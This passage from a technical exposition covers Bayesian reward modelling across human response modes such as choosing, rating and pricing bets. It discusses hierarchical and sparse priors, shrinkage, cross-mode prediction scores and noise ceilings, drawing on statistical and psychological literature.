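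The shared value depends partly on which modes the developer happened to collect. As the previous section showed, the P-bet ranks first as long as the prize weight is below 16.5 cents, so at 15 cents the shared reward favours it. If the developer adds buying prices, and these give a weight of 20 cents as the selling prices did, the average of the three modes is 16.7 cents and the shared reward favours the $-bet, even though nobody's answers have changed. A different prior can also change the result. One that penalises absolute deviations instead of squared ones would put the shared weight at the median, 20 cents.

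### What restores identification

Showing people the same items in several modes separates the effect of the mode from the quality of the items. If people rate one set of bets and price another, the ratings could be high because people rate generously or because the bets are attractive. If they rate and price the same bets, a difference between the modes can't come from the bets, assuming each bet's value stays the same between the two occasions. The comparison shows only how the modes differ, not which of them is right.

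Reference items can fix the zero and the unit of the value scale. For example, a developer might ask people to rate a sure $0 and a sure $10, and define the values of these items as zero and ten. The two average ratings then determine the offset and scale of a straight-line link between value and rating, while a curved link needs more reference items. This assumes that people value the reference items the same way in every mode.

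Other remedies set the shared value by convention or prior knowledge. The table applies four of them to the prize weights of 10 and 20 cents, keeping the weight on chance at 3 cents.

| Rule | Shared prize weight | Deviation in choosing | Deviation in pricing | Bet that ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing is the anchor | 10 cents | 0 | +10 | P-bet |
| Pricing is the anchor | 20 cents | −10 | 0 | $-bet |
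| Deviations sum to zero | 15 cents | −5 | +5 | P-bet |
| Prior expects pricing to add 8 cents | 11 cents | −1 | +9 | P-bet |

All four rules predict the same choices and prices, but they don't all give an agent the same reward. Declaring one mode the anchor assumes that mode has no distortion. Making the deviations sum to zero assumes the distortions cancel across the modes in the dataset. The informative prior in the last row assumes the developer knows roughly how far pricing inflates the prize weight, which requires evidence from outside the dataset.

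### When a bias term absorbs the value

Such outside knowledge matters when researchers calibrate computer simulations, which means estimating a physical parameter from measurements. The simulator never matches reality perfectly, and the gap between them is called the model discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show that this discrepancy is confounded with the parameter, and that only meaningful priors can separate the two.

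*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan 2015) gives the example of a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator models work as efficiency times effort. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction causes losses that grow with effort. A model without a discrepancy term, fitted to 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, estimates the efficiency at 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007. This estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true value, and more data shrink the standard deviation without correcting the estimate.

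Adding a flexible discrepancy curve makes the posterior for efficiency much wider, but the posterior still misses the true value. Extra data don't narrow it, because for any efficiency, some discrepancy curve matches reality perfectly. Predictions within the measured range are good and improve with more data, but predictions far outside it remain unreliable. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with a realistic prior on the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version of this prior, the discrepancy is zero and flat at zero effort and slopes downward at two higher effort levels.

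Like the discrepancy curve, the item-specific bias from the previous section can account for any gap between the assumed shared values and the average prices. If the biases vary smoothly with the features, the model may predict prices for similar bets very well even when the shared values are badly wrong, so accurate predictions within a mode are little evidence about the reward.

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, argues that the usual method leaves the parameter undefined, and proposes a prior that makes the bias orthogonal to the simulator's gradient. In a weighted-sum reward, the bias then couldn't contain anything that a change in the weights could reproduce. This defines the weights, but a developer who applied it to prices alone would count any inflated weight on the prize as part of the person's values. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points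 out that different constraints on the bias define the parameter differently, and that the value so defined may not be the true one.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias. If nothing constrains the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. The planner might ignore the reward and produce what the person does anyway, or the person might want the exact opposite of what they seem to want and always act against it.

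Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the opposite reward and its planner are about as simple as the original pair, and that some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. They argue only informally that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

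Models of response modes restrict the planner much more than this, but the two readings of the P-bet and $-bet prices are a mild case of the same problem. Choices that favour the P-bet support the anchoring account only if choosing is the less distorted mode. Using a prior that centres every mode deviation on zero also involves an assumption about which mode is distorted. Under that prior, an inflated prize weight in pricing and a deflated one in choosing are equally likely, although Tversky and colleagues attributed most reversals to overpricing.

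## How hierarchical priors pull mode parameters together

How strongly partial pooling pulls the modes together depends on the between-mode spread τ. A developer can fix τ by hand or use a hierarchical prior, which gives τ its own prior distribution so that the answers help set its value.

### The full model

Suppose that people answer with a number in mode m. The full model then combines the freedoms described earlier, except the item-specific biases:

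vₘ(x) = Σ wₘₖ·xₖ, summing over the features k

answer = aₘ + bₘ·hₘ(vₘ(x)) + ε

Here hₘ is a rising curve that reduces to a straight line when the mode has no bends. In a choice the offset cancels, the logistic curve replaces hₘ, and bₘ plays the part of β. Each parameter is a shared value plus a deviation:

| Parameter | Prior | What its τ measures |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | aₘ = a + deviation | How much the general level of answers varies between modes |
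| Scale | log bₘ = log b + deviation | How much the spread of answers varies |
| Link shape | bends in hₘ = 0 + deviation | How far the curves depart from straight lines |
| Attribute weight | wₘₖ = wₖ + deviation | How much the importance of a feature varies |

The deviations are normal with mean zero, as before, but each row now has its own τ. With a single τ, a large difference in offsets would also let the weights vary more across modes, even if people weighed the features identically in every mode. The logarithm keeps the scale positive. Offsets measured in marks and dollars need a common unit before they can share a prior, so the developer might first divide each mode's answers by their standard deviation.

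The model has many parameters, but how freely they can vary matters more than how many there are. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) make this argument about models of gambling choices in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*. Researchers often simplify such models by fixing parameters at convenient values, sometimes without justification. A prior can instead constrain these parameters while still letting strong data change their estimates.

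Market researchers had joined several response modes in one Bayesian model by the early 2000s. They use conjoint analysis, which infers attribute weights from people's reactions to descriptions of products. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describe models with the same structure as the one above, in which each mode has its own rule for turning a latent value into an answer. Marshall and Bradlow (2002), in *A unified approach to conjoint analysis models*, built a model that accepts ratings, rankings, choices or points divided among products. A second source supplies the prior for the weights. In their data on new cars, this source was people's direct statements about how much they valued each feature. These statements pull the estimated weights toward themselves without fixing them. (The next section takes up whether pooling improves predictions.)

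### The shrinkage factor

Consider one attribute weight. The answers in mode m give an estimate ŵₘ with standard error s, and the prior places the true weight wₘ around the shared weight w with standard deviation τ. When both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule averages the two values and weights each by one over its variance:

estimate of wₘ = (ŵₘ/s² + w/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² and rearranging gives

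estimate of wₘ = w + [τ² / (τ² + s²)]·(ŵₘ − w)

The bracketed term is the shrinkage factor, the share of the observed deviation that the model keeps. It is zero when τ is zero, one half when τ equals s, and close to one when τ is much larger than s. More answers make s smaller, so a mode with many answers keeps most of its deviation.

Suppose the payoff weight comes out at 1.0 in choosing and 1.6 in pricing, each with a standard error of 0.3. The two estimates are equally precise, so the best estimate of the shared weight is 1.3, and each mode's estimate moves toward it:

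| τ | Share kept | Weight in choosing | Weight in pricing | Standard error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.45 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.08 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Very large | 100% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.30 |

The top row shows complete pooling and the bottom row shows separate estimation. The standard errors assume that τ is known, so the smaller ones are justified only if the modes are as similar as the assumed τ implies.

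A mode with more data has more influence on the shared weight. If the standard error for choosing is 0.1 and τ is 0.1, the shared weight is 1.10 and the pricing weight falls from 1.6 to 1.15.

The value of τ also limits how much data from one mode can reveal about another. Suppose that 100 price answers give the standard error of 0.3, so that a single answer would give 3. If τ is 0.3, the true weights in two modes differ by a random amount with variance 2τ², or 0.18. Even unlimited choices then leave a variance of 0.18 in the estimate of the pricing weight. Fifty price answers would give the same variance, since 3²/50 is also 0.18. If τ is 0.1, the remaining variance is only 0.02, and unlimited choices are worth 450 price answers.

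Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic to borrow information from earlier studies. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, describe a trial of the drug ramipril in 20 children with Alport syndrome, a rare disease. The analysis also used observational data from 70 patients. Once it allowed for differences between the two sources, the observational data carried about as much information as 26 trial patients would have.

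### Why two modes reveal little about τ

The difference between the two estimates is 0.6. Under the model, such a difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 2τ² + 2s². The τ that makes it most probable sets this variance equal to the squared difference:

2τ² + 2(0.3)² = 0.6², which gives τ = 0.3

The shrinkage factor is then one half and the pricing weight is 1.45. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula for two medical trials, whose results correspond to the two modes.

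The estimate of τ is fragile. Choosing w and τ together to maximise the likelihood of the two weights gives a τ of zero, because moving w to the midpoint accounts for part of the variation. The likelihood of the difference is also nearly flat in τ. The observed difference is 86% as probable with a τ of zero as with the best value, and 62% as probable with a τ of 1. The data therefore can't rule out identical weights or very different ones.

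The formula often returns zero even when the modes differ. If the true τ were 0.3, it would return zero in 52% of repeated samples with these standard errors. In simulations by Friede and colleagues, pairs of trials with 25 patients each gave an estimate of zero 47% of the time at a true spread of 0.5, which they count as substantial. A developer who uses an estimate of zero gets the noise-only model and standard errors that are too small. Friede and colleagues recommend averaging over the plausible values of τ, which requires a prior.

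### Priors on the between-mode spread

In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) compared several priors for τ. A uniform prior treats all values up to some limit as equally likely. A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it is nearly flat for small values and then falls off quickly. A half-Cauchy prior has a similar peak at zero but a much longer tail.

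With two modes, the uniform prior fails unless it has an upper limit. At large values of τ, doubling τ roughly halves the likelihood, so the range from 10 to 20 gets about as much posterior probability as the range from 1,000 to 2,000, which is 100 times as wide. The total is therefore infinite, which in effect sets τ to infinity and prevents any pooling. With three groups the total is finite, but the tail can still be unreasonably long. Gelman showed this with data on test coaching programmes at three schools, where a half-Cauchy prior removed most of the unrealistic values. He considered the uniform prior a good starting point with about five groups or more, but few reward datasets have five response modes.

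The table shows the pricing weight in the running example after averaging over τ:

| Prior on τ | Median of prior | 95% of prior lies below | Weight in pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.8 | 1.43 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1.49 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
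| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 1.55 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 50 | 95 | 1.57 |

Changing the scale of the half-normal matters a good deal, but replacing it with a half-Cauchy of the same median changes almost nothing. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) also found, in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, that the range holding most of the prior probability matters more than the exact curve. The tail has more effect when the modes clearly disagree. If pricing had given 4.0 instead of 1.6, the half-Cauchy in the table would pull the weight down only to 3.94, while the half-normal with the same median would pull it down to 3.84.

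Statisticians don't agree on a default prior for τ. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued for the half-Cauchy as a replacement for the older inverse-gamma prior, whose results can depend heavily on an arbitrary setting when τ is near zero. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, records a later move to a half-normal with scale one. With two or three modes, the half-normal seems safer because the data can do little to rule out the very large values that a long-tailed prior allows. But a scale of one makes sense only if the parameters are in units where a deviation of one would be large.

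To choose the scale, a developer can think about differences between modes instead of τ itself. Röver and colleagues note that the median difference between two randomly chosen groups is 0.95τ, so someone who expects a typical gap of 0.3 between two modes' weights should favour values of τ near 0.3. Bounded scores also limit the plausible values of τ. If scores run from one to five, a τ for offsets that isn't well below one mark should raise suspicion, because the normal distribution would put many averages outside that range.

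Past studies can also supply a prior. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015) used 6,492 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of other studies) to estimate how much medical results usually vary, in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*. A reward modeller could do the same on a smaller scale with published experiments that compare choosing and pricing, such as the 84 sets that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed.

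### Replication from attributes and people

A dataset with two modes has only one difference in payoff weights, but it may have differences in the weights of many other attributes. If all of them share one τ, each adds evidence about it. Suppose every weight has a standard error of 0.3 in both modes, the estimation errors are independent, and the average squared difference is 0.36, as in the example. The 95% confidence interval for τ then narrows as follows:

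| Number of attributes | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 13.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.19 to 0.43 |

Twenty attributes are enough to reject a τ of zero here, but the upper end of the interval is still more than four times the lower end. With only the three features of a simple bet, the estimate of τ will depend mostly on its prior.

This use of attributes depends on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the developer has no reason to expect a larger deviation for one attribute than for another. The attributes must therefore be in comparable units, for example each scaled to a standard deviation of one. Even then, the assumption looks wrong for payoffs. Scale compatibility predicts a larger payoff weight in pricing, so a τ learned from colour, size and brand would probably be too small for payoffs. The developer could give money attributes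 their own τ, or centre their pricing deviations above zero.

The shortage of data is worse when offsets, scales, link shapes and weights each have their own τ. Gelman suggests treating the τs themselves as draws from a common distribution. For an experiment with nine sources of variation, he gave the nine spreads a common half-Cauchy prior and estimated the prior's scale from the data. This mostly lowered the implausibly high ends of the intervals and left the middle estimates about the same. The approach again requires the τs to be in comparable units.

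People supply a different kind of replication. For person i in mode m, the weight might be

wᵢₘ = wᵢ + dₘ + eᵢₘ

where wᵢ is the person's own shared weight, dₘ is the mode's average effect on everyone, and eᵢₘ is that person's individual response to the mode. A thousand people give a thousand values of eᵢₘ, so their spread is easy to learn if each person answers enough questions in both modes. Individual data are often thin, though. Rossi and Allenby report that records of household purchases rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. A prior for people is therefore useful as well as a prior for modes.

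Data from a thousand people who both choose and price still provide only two values of dₘ, so they don't show how much a third mode would differ. The large sample does shrink the standard errors of the average weights until the prior on τ hardly affects the estimates. With standard errors of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the pricing weight is 1.58 at a τ of 0.1 and 1.60 at a τ of 0.5.

Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than random sampling, because it describes what the developer knows in advance and not how the modes came about. Some statisticians object to treating groups as random draws, and the objection seems even stronger for response modes, since nobody picked choosing, rating and pricing at random from a population of modes. But if the developer knows that ratings resemble choices more than prices do, the modes aren't exchangeable, and the prior should include that knowledge.

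### A few large deviations among many small ones

A normal prior works best when all the deviations are roughly the same size, which may not be true across response modes. According to *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis*, the weights from ratings and choices differ little overall, but brand names tend to count for more in ratings and prices for more in choices.

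Psychometricians have studied the same problem in questionnaires. Before comparing countries on a trait such as mathematical ability, they check that each question works the same way everywhere. A question's intercept, the expected answer at a trait level of zero, resembles an offset, and its loading resembles a scale or an attribute weight. Under exact measurement invariance, both are equal in all groups. *BSEM Measurement Invariance Analysis* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2013) relaxed this to approximate invariance, in which each difference between groups in an intercept or loading has a normal prior with mean zero and a small variance, such as 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1).

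The method was tested on simulated answers to six questions from ten groups of 500 people. Seven of the 60 intercepts and seven of the 60 loadings were 0.2 too high. With a prior variance of 0.01, the method detected each of these 14 deviations in at least 93% of the simulated datasets, but it also flagged one unchanged loading in 52% of them. Raising the prior variance to 0.10 made detection worse because the standard errors grew along with the estimates, and one deviation was found only 15% of the time.

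With the small-variance prior, the model also estimated the groups' average traits and variances less accurately than a model that ignored the deviations. The prior pulled each unusual parameter toward the average and pushed the normal ones slightly the other way, which distorted the comparison between groups. Muthén and Asparouhov therefore recommend then freeing the flagged parameters and holding the rest exactly equal. This gave the best results, but in the simulation they freed the 14 parameters known to deviate, and real users would sometimes free others.

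Sparse priors do both steps at once by allowing a few large deviations while holding the rest near zero. The spike-and-slab prior assigns each deviation to one of two distributions, a spike at or very near zero or a wide slab. Suppose a developer compares ten weights in choosing and pricing, and each difference has a standard error of 0.1. Nine of the differences are 0.1, and the tenth, in the payoff weight, is 1.0. A normal prior fitted to all ten keeps 91% of every difference, so the small ones shrink only to 0.091 and the large one falls to 0.91. A spike-and-slab prior with a 10% chance of the slab and a slab standard deviation of 1 keeps about 2% of each small difference and 99% of the large one.

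Brandt, Chen and Bauer (2022) found a similar contrast in *Bayesian penalty methods for evaluating measurement invariance in moderated nonlinear factor analysis*. When many personal characteristics could affect the answers to a question, normal and small-variance priors could miss the ones that did, and finding them required priors such as the spike-and-slab.

The horseshoe prior replaces the two groups with a continuous range. Each deviation gets its own multiplier λₖ:

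dₖ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ·λₖ, where λₖ is half-Cauchy with scale 1

The shrinkage factor becomes τ²λₖ²/(τ²λₖ² + s²). A normal prior with τ equal to s keeps half of every deviation. Under the horseshoe with the same τ, the share kept is most likely to be near zero or one, and a graph of its distribution looks like a horseshoe.

Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, point out that the horseshoe hardly restrains large deviations, which is harmful when the data identify them poorly. For example, if people in a small sample always pick the bet with the larger prize, the logistic likelihood keeps rising as the prize weight grows. The paper's regularised horseshoe also limits large deviations, as if they came from a normal slab with a standard deviation c that the developer can set or estimate.

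Researchers use the same priors in transfer learning, where data from one task help with another. *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage* (2025) models the new task's weights as the old task's weights plus a sparse set of differences, for which the horseshoe is one possible prior. *TRACE* (2026) describes two further methods, one with a spike-and-slab prior and one with a horseshoe.

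In clinical trials, commensurate priors centre the current trial's parameter on the value from earlier trials and let the data determine how closely the two should agree. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012) developed them in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials* for cases with only a few earlier studies, where the between-study spread is hard to estimate. *Methods for information-sharing in network meta-analysis* describes a version in which the precision (one over the variance of the difference) comes from either a spike around 20, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.22, or a slab that allows values near zero. In a reward model, the choice weights could take the place of the earlier trials. The pricing weights would then borrow heavily from them if the two seemed to agree, and very little otherwise.

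### Link curves that shrink toward a straight line

A link curve needs a prior that favours a simple shape without ruling out bends. On a rating scale, one option is to let the gaps between neighbouring cutpoints vary around a common size:

gapₘⱼ = gapₘ·exp(eₘⱼ), with eₘⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

When τ is zero, all the gaps are equal and the scale is linear except at its two ends. When τ is 0.2, most gaps are between 0.68 and 1.48 times the typical one. The exponential keeps every gap positive, so the cutpoints stay in order. For prices, the developer can divide the value range into segments and apply the same formula to each segment's slope, so the curve always rises.

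A five-mark scale has four cutpoints and only three gaps between them, so the data again provide little information about τ. Penalised-complexity priors, which Röver and colleagues describe for the spread between studies, favour the simpler model by putting an exponential distribution on τ. The exponential density starts to fall at zero, whereas a half-normal density is almost flat there. An exponential prior is reasonable if the developer thinks the link is probably close to straight, but if most people avoid the end marks, the prior may flatten a real bend.

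### The same prior as a penalty

In a neural reward model, a shared network called the body can turn each option into a list of learned features φ(x). A separate final layer for each mode, called a head, then computes that mode's value:

vₘ(x) = (w + dₘ)·φ(x)

The negative logarithm of a normal prior on dₘ is a squared penalty plus a constant, so finding the most probable heads for a fixed τ means minimising

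− Σ log Pr(answer) + Σ ‖dₘ‖² / (2τ²)

The first sum runs over all answers and the second over the modes. With normal errors and τ = 0.1, this gives 1.27 and 1.33 for the two payoff weights, the same values as before. Evgeniou and Pontil proposed a penalty of this kind in 2004 for learning several related tasks together.

If the training code averages the first term over n answers instead of summing it, the developer has to divide the penalty by n as well. Otherwise the pull toward the shared head won't weaken as n grows. The network can also reduce the penalty without changing its predictions. If every feature becomes ten times larger and the heads become ten times smaller, the penalty falls by a factor of 100. Fixing the size of the features prevents this, as does penalising the difference between each head's output and the shared output.

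A developer can't choose τ by minimizing the training loss, because the penalty always falls as τ rises. Instead, they can compare several values on held-out answers or use a Bayesian method that averages over τ.

Another approach fits the modes in sequence. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) summarises Trans-Lasso, which first fits all the relevant source data and then fits the errors that remain in the target data. Both fits penalise absolute sizes, which sets many of the differences between source and target to exactly zero. The developer could fit the choices first and then let a few weights differ for pricing. This is convenient, but Rossi and Allenby warn that staged analyses have difficulty carrying uncertainty from the first stage into the second.

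### Sampling when the spread is small

Bayesian software usually explores the posterior by taking many small random steps, and a small τ makes this difficult. A deviation can range over several units when τ is 1 but has to stay within a few hundredths of zero when τ is 0.01, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel. Steps large enough to cross the wide part in a reasonable time are too large for the neck. The sampler may therefore miss the small values of τ, where the modes are nearly identical, and overestimate the differences between them. Piironen and Vehtari report that the horseshoe produces an especially extreme funnel.

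The usual remedy is to use non-centred parameters. The sampler explores a standardised deviation zₘ, and the model multiplies it by τ:

zₘ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

wₘ = w + τ·zₘ

The model for wₘ is the same as before, but the prior range of zₘ no longer depends on τ, so the neck disappears when the data are weak. *Sequential Federated Analysis of Early Outbreak Data Applied to Incubation Period Estimation* uses this form with a half-normal prior on τ to combine estimates from several sites.

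The non-centred form can be slow when the data are highly informative. If the answers determine a deviation of 0.3 almost exactly, zₘ must be close to 3 when τ is 0.1 and close to 0.3 when τ is 1, so the sampler has to move through another narrow, curved region. A developer with data on many choices but few prices may need the centred form for choosing and the non-centred form for pricing.

*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* considers using two models instead. One sets τ to exactly zero, and the other uses a prior that keeps τ clearly above zero, which removes the neck of the funnel. If every τ is zero, the first model is the noise-only model. The second requires the developer to decide in advance which differences between modes are too small to matter.

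## Predicting one mode from another

A developer who compares values of τ on held-out answers has to choose carefully which answers to hold out, because a model can do well at one kind of cross-mode prediction and badly at another. The term can mean predicting prices from choices alone, or predicting them mainly from other prices, with choices as additional data.

### Three scores

Suppose a developer has choices, ratings and prices, and wants to predict prices. For the unseen-mode score, the model trains on the choices and ratings and never sees a price. For the calibrated score, it also gets a few prices, perhaps five, and uses them to set the offset and scale before it predicts the rest. The transfer gain compares two models on the same held-out prices. Both train on the same set of other prices, but one of them also trains on the choices and ratings:

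transfer gain = log score with all modes − log score with prices alone

The log score is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the answer that occurred, summed over the held-out answers. A model that gave a 60% probability to the option a person chose gets ln 0.6, or −0.51, for that choice. For prices, the score uses the height of the predicted bell curve instead of a probability, so it depends on the unit. Recording prices in cents instead of dollars lowers each price's score by 4.6 for both models, so the gain stays the same.

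| Score | Training answers from the target mode | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen-mode | None | Whether the shared value carries over to a new mode |
| Calibrated | A few | Whether an offset and a scale are enough to connect the shared value to the answers |
| Transfer gain | A full training set | How far the mode's link shape and attribute weights should move from the shared ones |

Calibration matters most when the modes use different units. With the choice weights from the earlier example, the P-bet is worth $3.37 and the $-bet $2.59. If a person rates a sure $0 at 1 and a sure $10 at 5, a straight line through those points gives a rating of 1 + 0.4v, where v is the value in dollars. This predicts ratings of 2.3 for the P-bet and 2.0 for the $-bet. If people rate the $-bet higher, no offset or positive scale can correct the predicted order, and the developer should look at the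 weights.

A calibration fitted to only a few answers is also unreliable. With k calibration answers, each freely fitted parameter lowers the log score by roughly 1/(2k) per held-out answer. Fitting an offset and a scale to five answers therefore lowers the score by about 0.2 per answer, even if the relationship is exactly linear. Priors on the offset and scale reduce this loss.

### What an unseen mode can show

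The developer can't use the unseen-mode score to judge how much freedom the target mode needs, even though that score looks like the toughest test. The model's prize weight for ratings, for example, is the shared weight w plus a deviation d. If ratings are the unseen mode, the training data contain none, so the likelihood doesn't contain d and the posterior for d is the same as its prior, which is centred on zero. The model's best guess for the rating weight is therefore w.

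The score depends on how well the model estimated w. Suppose the prize weight is 10 cents in choosing and 20 cents in pricing, and the variance of the pricing estimate is a third as large. A noise-only model averages the two estimates by precision and gets 17.5 cents. A partially pooled model with a large enough τ counts them almost equally and gets about 15. If the weight in ratings is actually 12 cents, both models are too high, but the partially pooled one is closer. It also ranks the P-bet first, as the ratings do, while the noise-only model's estimate is above the 16.5-cent threshold, so that model ranks the $-bet first. The partially pooled model scores better on the unseen mode because less of what is specific to pricing enters its shared weight.

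Two versions of the partially pooled model differ in whether they let ratings have their own weight. Until they receive some ratings, both use 15 cents and rank every pair of bets the same way.

The log score can separate the two versions slightly, because the freer one makes wider predictions. If τ is 5 cents and there is unlimited choice and price data, the standard deviation of the freer version's predicted rating weight is 6.1 cents, so a 95% interval runs from 3 to 27 cents. But one new mode supplies only one deviation per attribute, which is little evidence about τ. To find out whether ratings need their own weight, the developer has to train on some ratings and check whether moving the weight toward 12 cents improves the predictions for the others.

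The unseen-mode score also can't show which mode is closest to what people want. If the new mode were buying prices with a prize weight of 20 cents, a model anchored on selling prices would predict it best. This would show that people have the same habit when setting both kinds of price, but the habit could still be a distortion.

### The pattern of gains

The gain depends on how different the modes are and on how many answers the target mode has. In the earlier example with unlimited choices, a single price gives the payoff weight with a standard error of 3. With normal noise, an error e in the weight therefore lowers the expected log score by e²/(2 × 3²) per price. The table shows the expected gain for this example on 1,000 held-out prices, relative to a model trained on prices alone. The partially pooled model is given the true τ.

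| True τ | Training prices | Gain, noise-only model | Gain, partially pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +50 | +50 |
| 0 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
| 0 | 500 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | +40 | +42 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.3 | 500 | −9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 10 | −950 | +2 |
| 3 | 50 | −990 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 500 | −999 | 0 |

If the noise-only model is right, the gain is largest when there are few prices and shrinks as more are added, but its expected value is never negative. In that case, once the noise level is set, the unseen-mode score is as good as that of a model trained on a very large number of prices.

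If the modes are related but different, the noise-only model helps when there are few training prices and hurts when there are many. With τ at 0.3, the change comes at 50 prices. It is better to repeat the test with several training sizes, because a developer who tests only with ten prices would conclude that the modes share everything, and one who tests only with 500 would conclude that pooling is harmful.

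When the modes have almost nothing in common, as with a τ of 3, the noise-only model does very badly and partial pooling gains almost nothing, so a separate model is the sensible choice.

In practice, the developer has to estimate τ, and this costs some of the gain. Setting τ to 0.3 when the true value is zero would lower the gain at 50 prices from 10 to 7.5. (The likelihood ratio test for pooling, which compares fits to the training answers, comes up in a later section.)

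### Which answers to hold out

Holding out answers at random is the easiest method, but it favours models that memorise. If 40 people price the same 50 bets, nearly every held-out price has dozens of other prices for the same bet in the training data. A model with a separate bias for each bet will predict the held-out prices well even if it has learned nothing about features.

Holding out whole bets prevents this. The developer can remove a bet only from the target mode or from every mode. If people's choices about the bet stay in the training data, the test shows how well its value carries over from choosing to pricing. If the developer removes those choices too, the model can use only the bet's features, so the test depends on the attribute weights. The second version is closer to how a reward model is used, since it will mostly score outcomes that nobody has evaluated.

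For choices, holding out pairs is an intermediate option. A model trained on choices of A over B and B over C can usually predict A over C without any information about features. Holding out every pair that contains A is a harder test.

Splitting the data by person tests whether the habits people show in a mode are common to people in general. A new person's weights are unknown, so the model has to average its predictions over the range of weights in the training group. If a developer wants to serve the same people again, holding out a later session is a better test, because a person's mood may affect all their answers in one sitting.

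### Scoring the order or the probability

A rank-based score uses only the order of the predictions. One example is the share of pairs of bets that the model ranks in the same order as people's prices do. Adding an offset, multiplying by a positive scale or applying an increasing link function doesn't change the order, so it doesn't affect the score. This makes the score useful for the unseen-mode test, where the model can't learn the offset, scale or link. But a model that predicts every price $5 too high would still get a perfect score.

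The log score depends on the offset, link and noise level, and it is very sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose people choose the P-bet 80% of the time. A model that gives the P-bet a probability of 80% has an expected log score of −0.50 per choice. A model that gives it 99% also predicts the P-bet, so it is right just as often, but its expected log score is −0.93, worse than the −0.69 from giving each option 50%.

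Some researchers instead report the average probability that a model gave to the observed answers. If people choose an option 80% of the time and the model gives it a probability of q, the expected value is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. This measure therefore favours overconfident models, while the expected log score is highest when q is 0.8.

Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, found this difference in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which 64 people made 138 choices between lotteries and another 138 a week later. The researchers fitted two models of risky choice to the first session: cumulative prospect theory, with seven parameters per person, and the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX), with four. They estimated each model both independently for each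 person and hierarchically, with the people partially pooled, and then predicted each person's choices in the second session.

The two methods differed by less than half a percentage point in average probability for both models. The other measure was deviance, which is −2 times the log score, so lower is better. For prospect theory, the mean deviance per person was 141 with hierarchical estimates and 149 with independent ones, a difference of 4 in log score. For TAX, the figures were 146 and 149. Random guessing would give 191.

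The two measures disagreed more when Scheibehenne and Pachur predicted people from group averages instead of their own estimates. The hierarchical averages did worse by 4.1 and 4.5 percentage points in average probability. But for TAX, their deviance was 151, compared with 209 for the independent averages, which was worse than guessing. (The means printed for prospect theory point the other way, but they contradict the paper's own text and are probably swapped.)

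The main reason was that pooling lowered choice sensitivity, a parameter that plays the same role as β. This made the hierarchical predictions less extreme, so they avoided a few heavily penalized errors. Choice sensitivity was also hard to tell apart from the curvature of the value function. In prospect theory, their group averages had a correlation of −0.92. In TAX, pooling pulled people's sensitivities so close together that the correlation between the two sessions fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Pooling can therefore improve predictions while removing real differences between people.

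With only 14 training choices per person instead of 138, the hierarchical estimates for TAX also did better in average probability, by about four points. This fits the pattern above, where pooling helps most when data are scarce. But the study pooled people within a single mode, so it doesn't show how much choices would help to predict prices.

### The noise ceiling

People don't always repeat their own answers, so no model can predict them perfectly. To estimate the highest possible accuracy, the developer can ask the same questions twice. If a person picks the more popular option in a pair with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, they agree with probability

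a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

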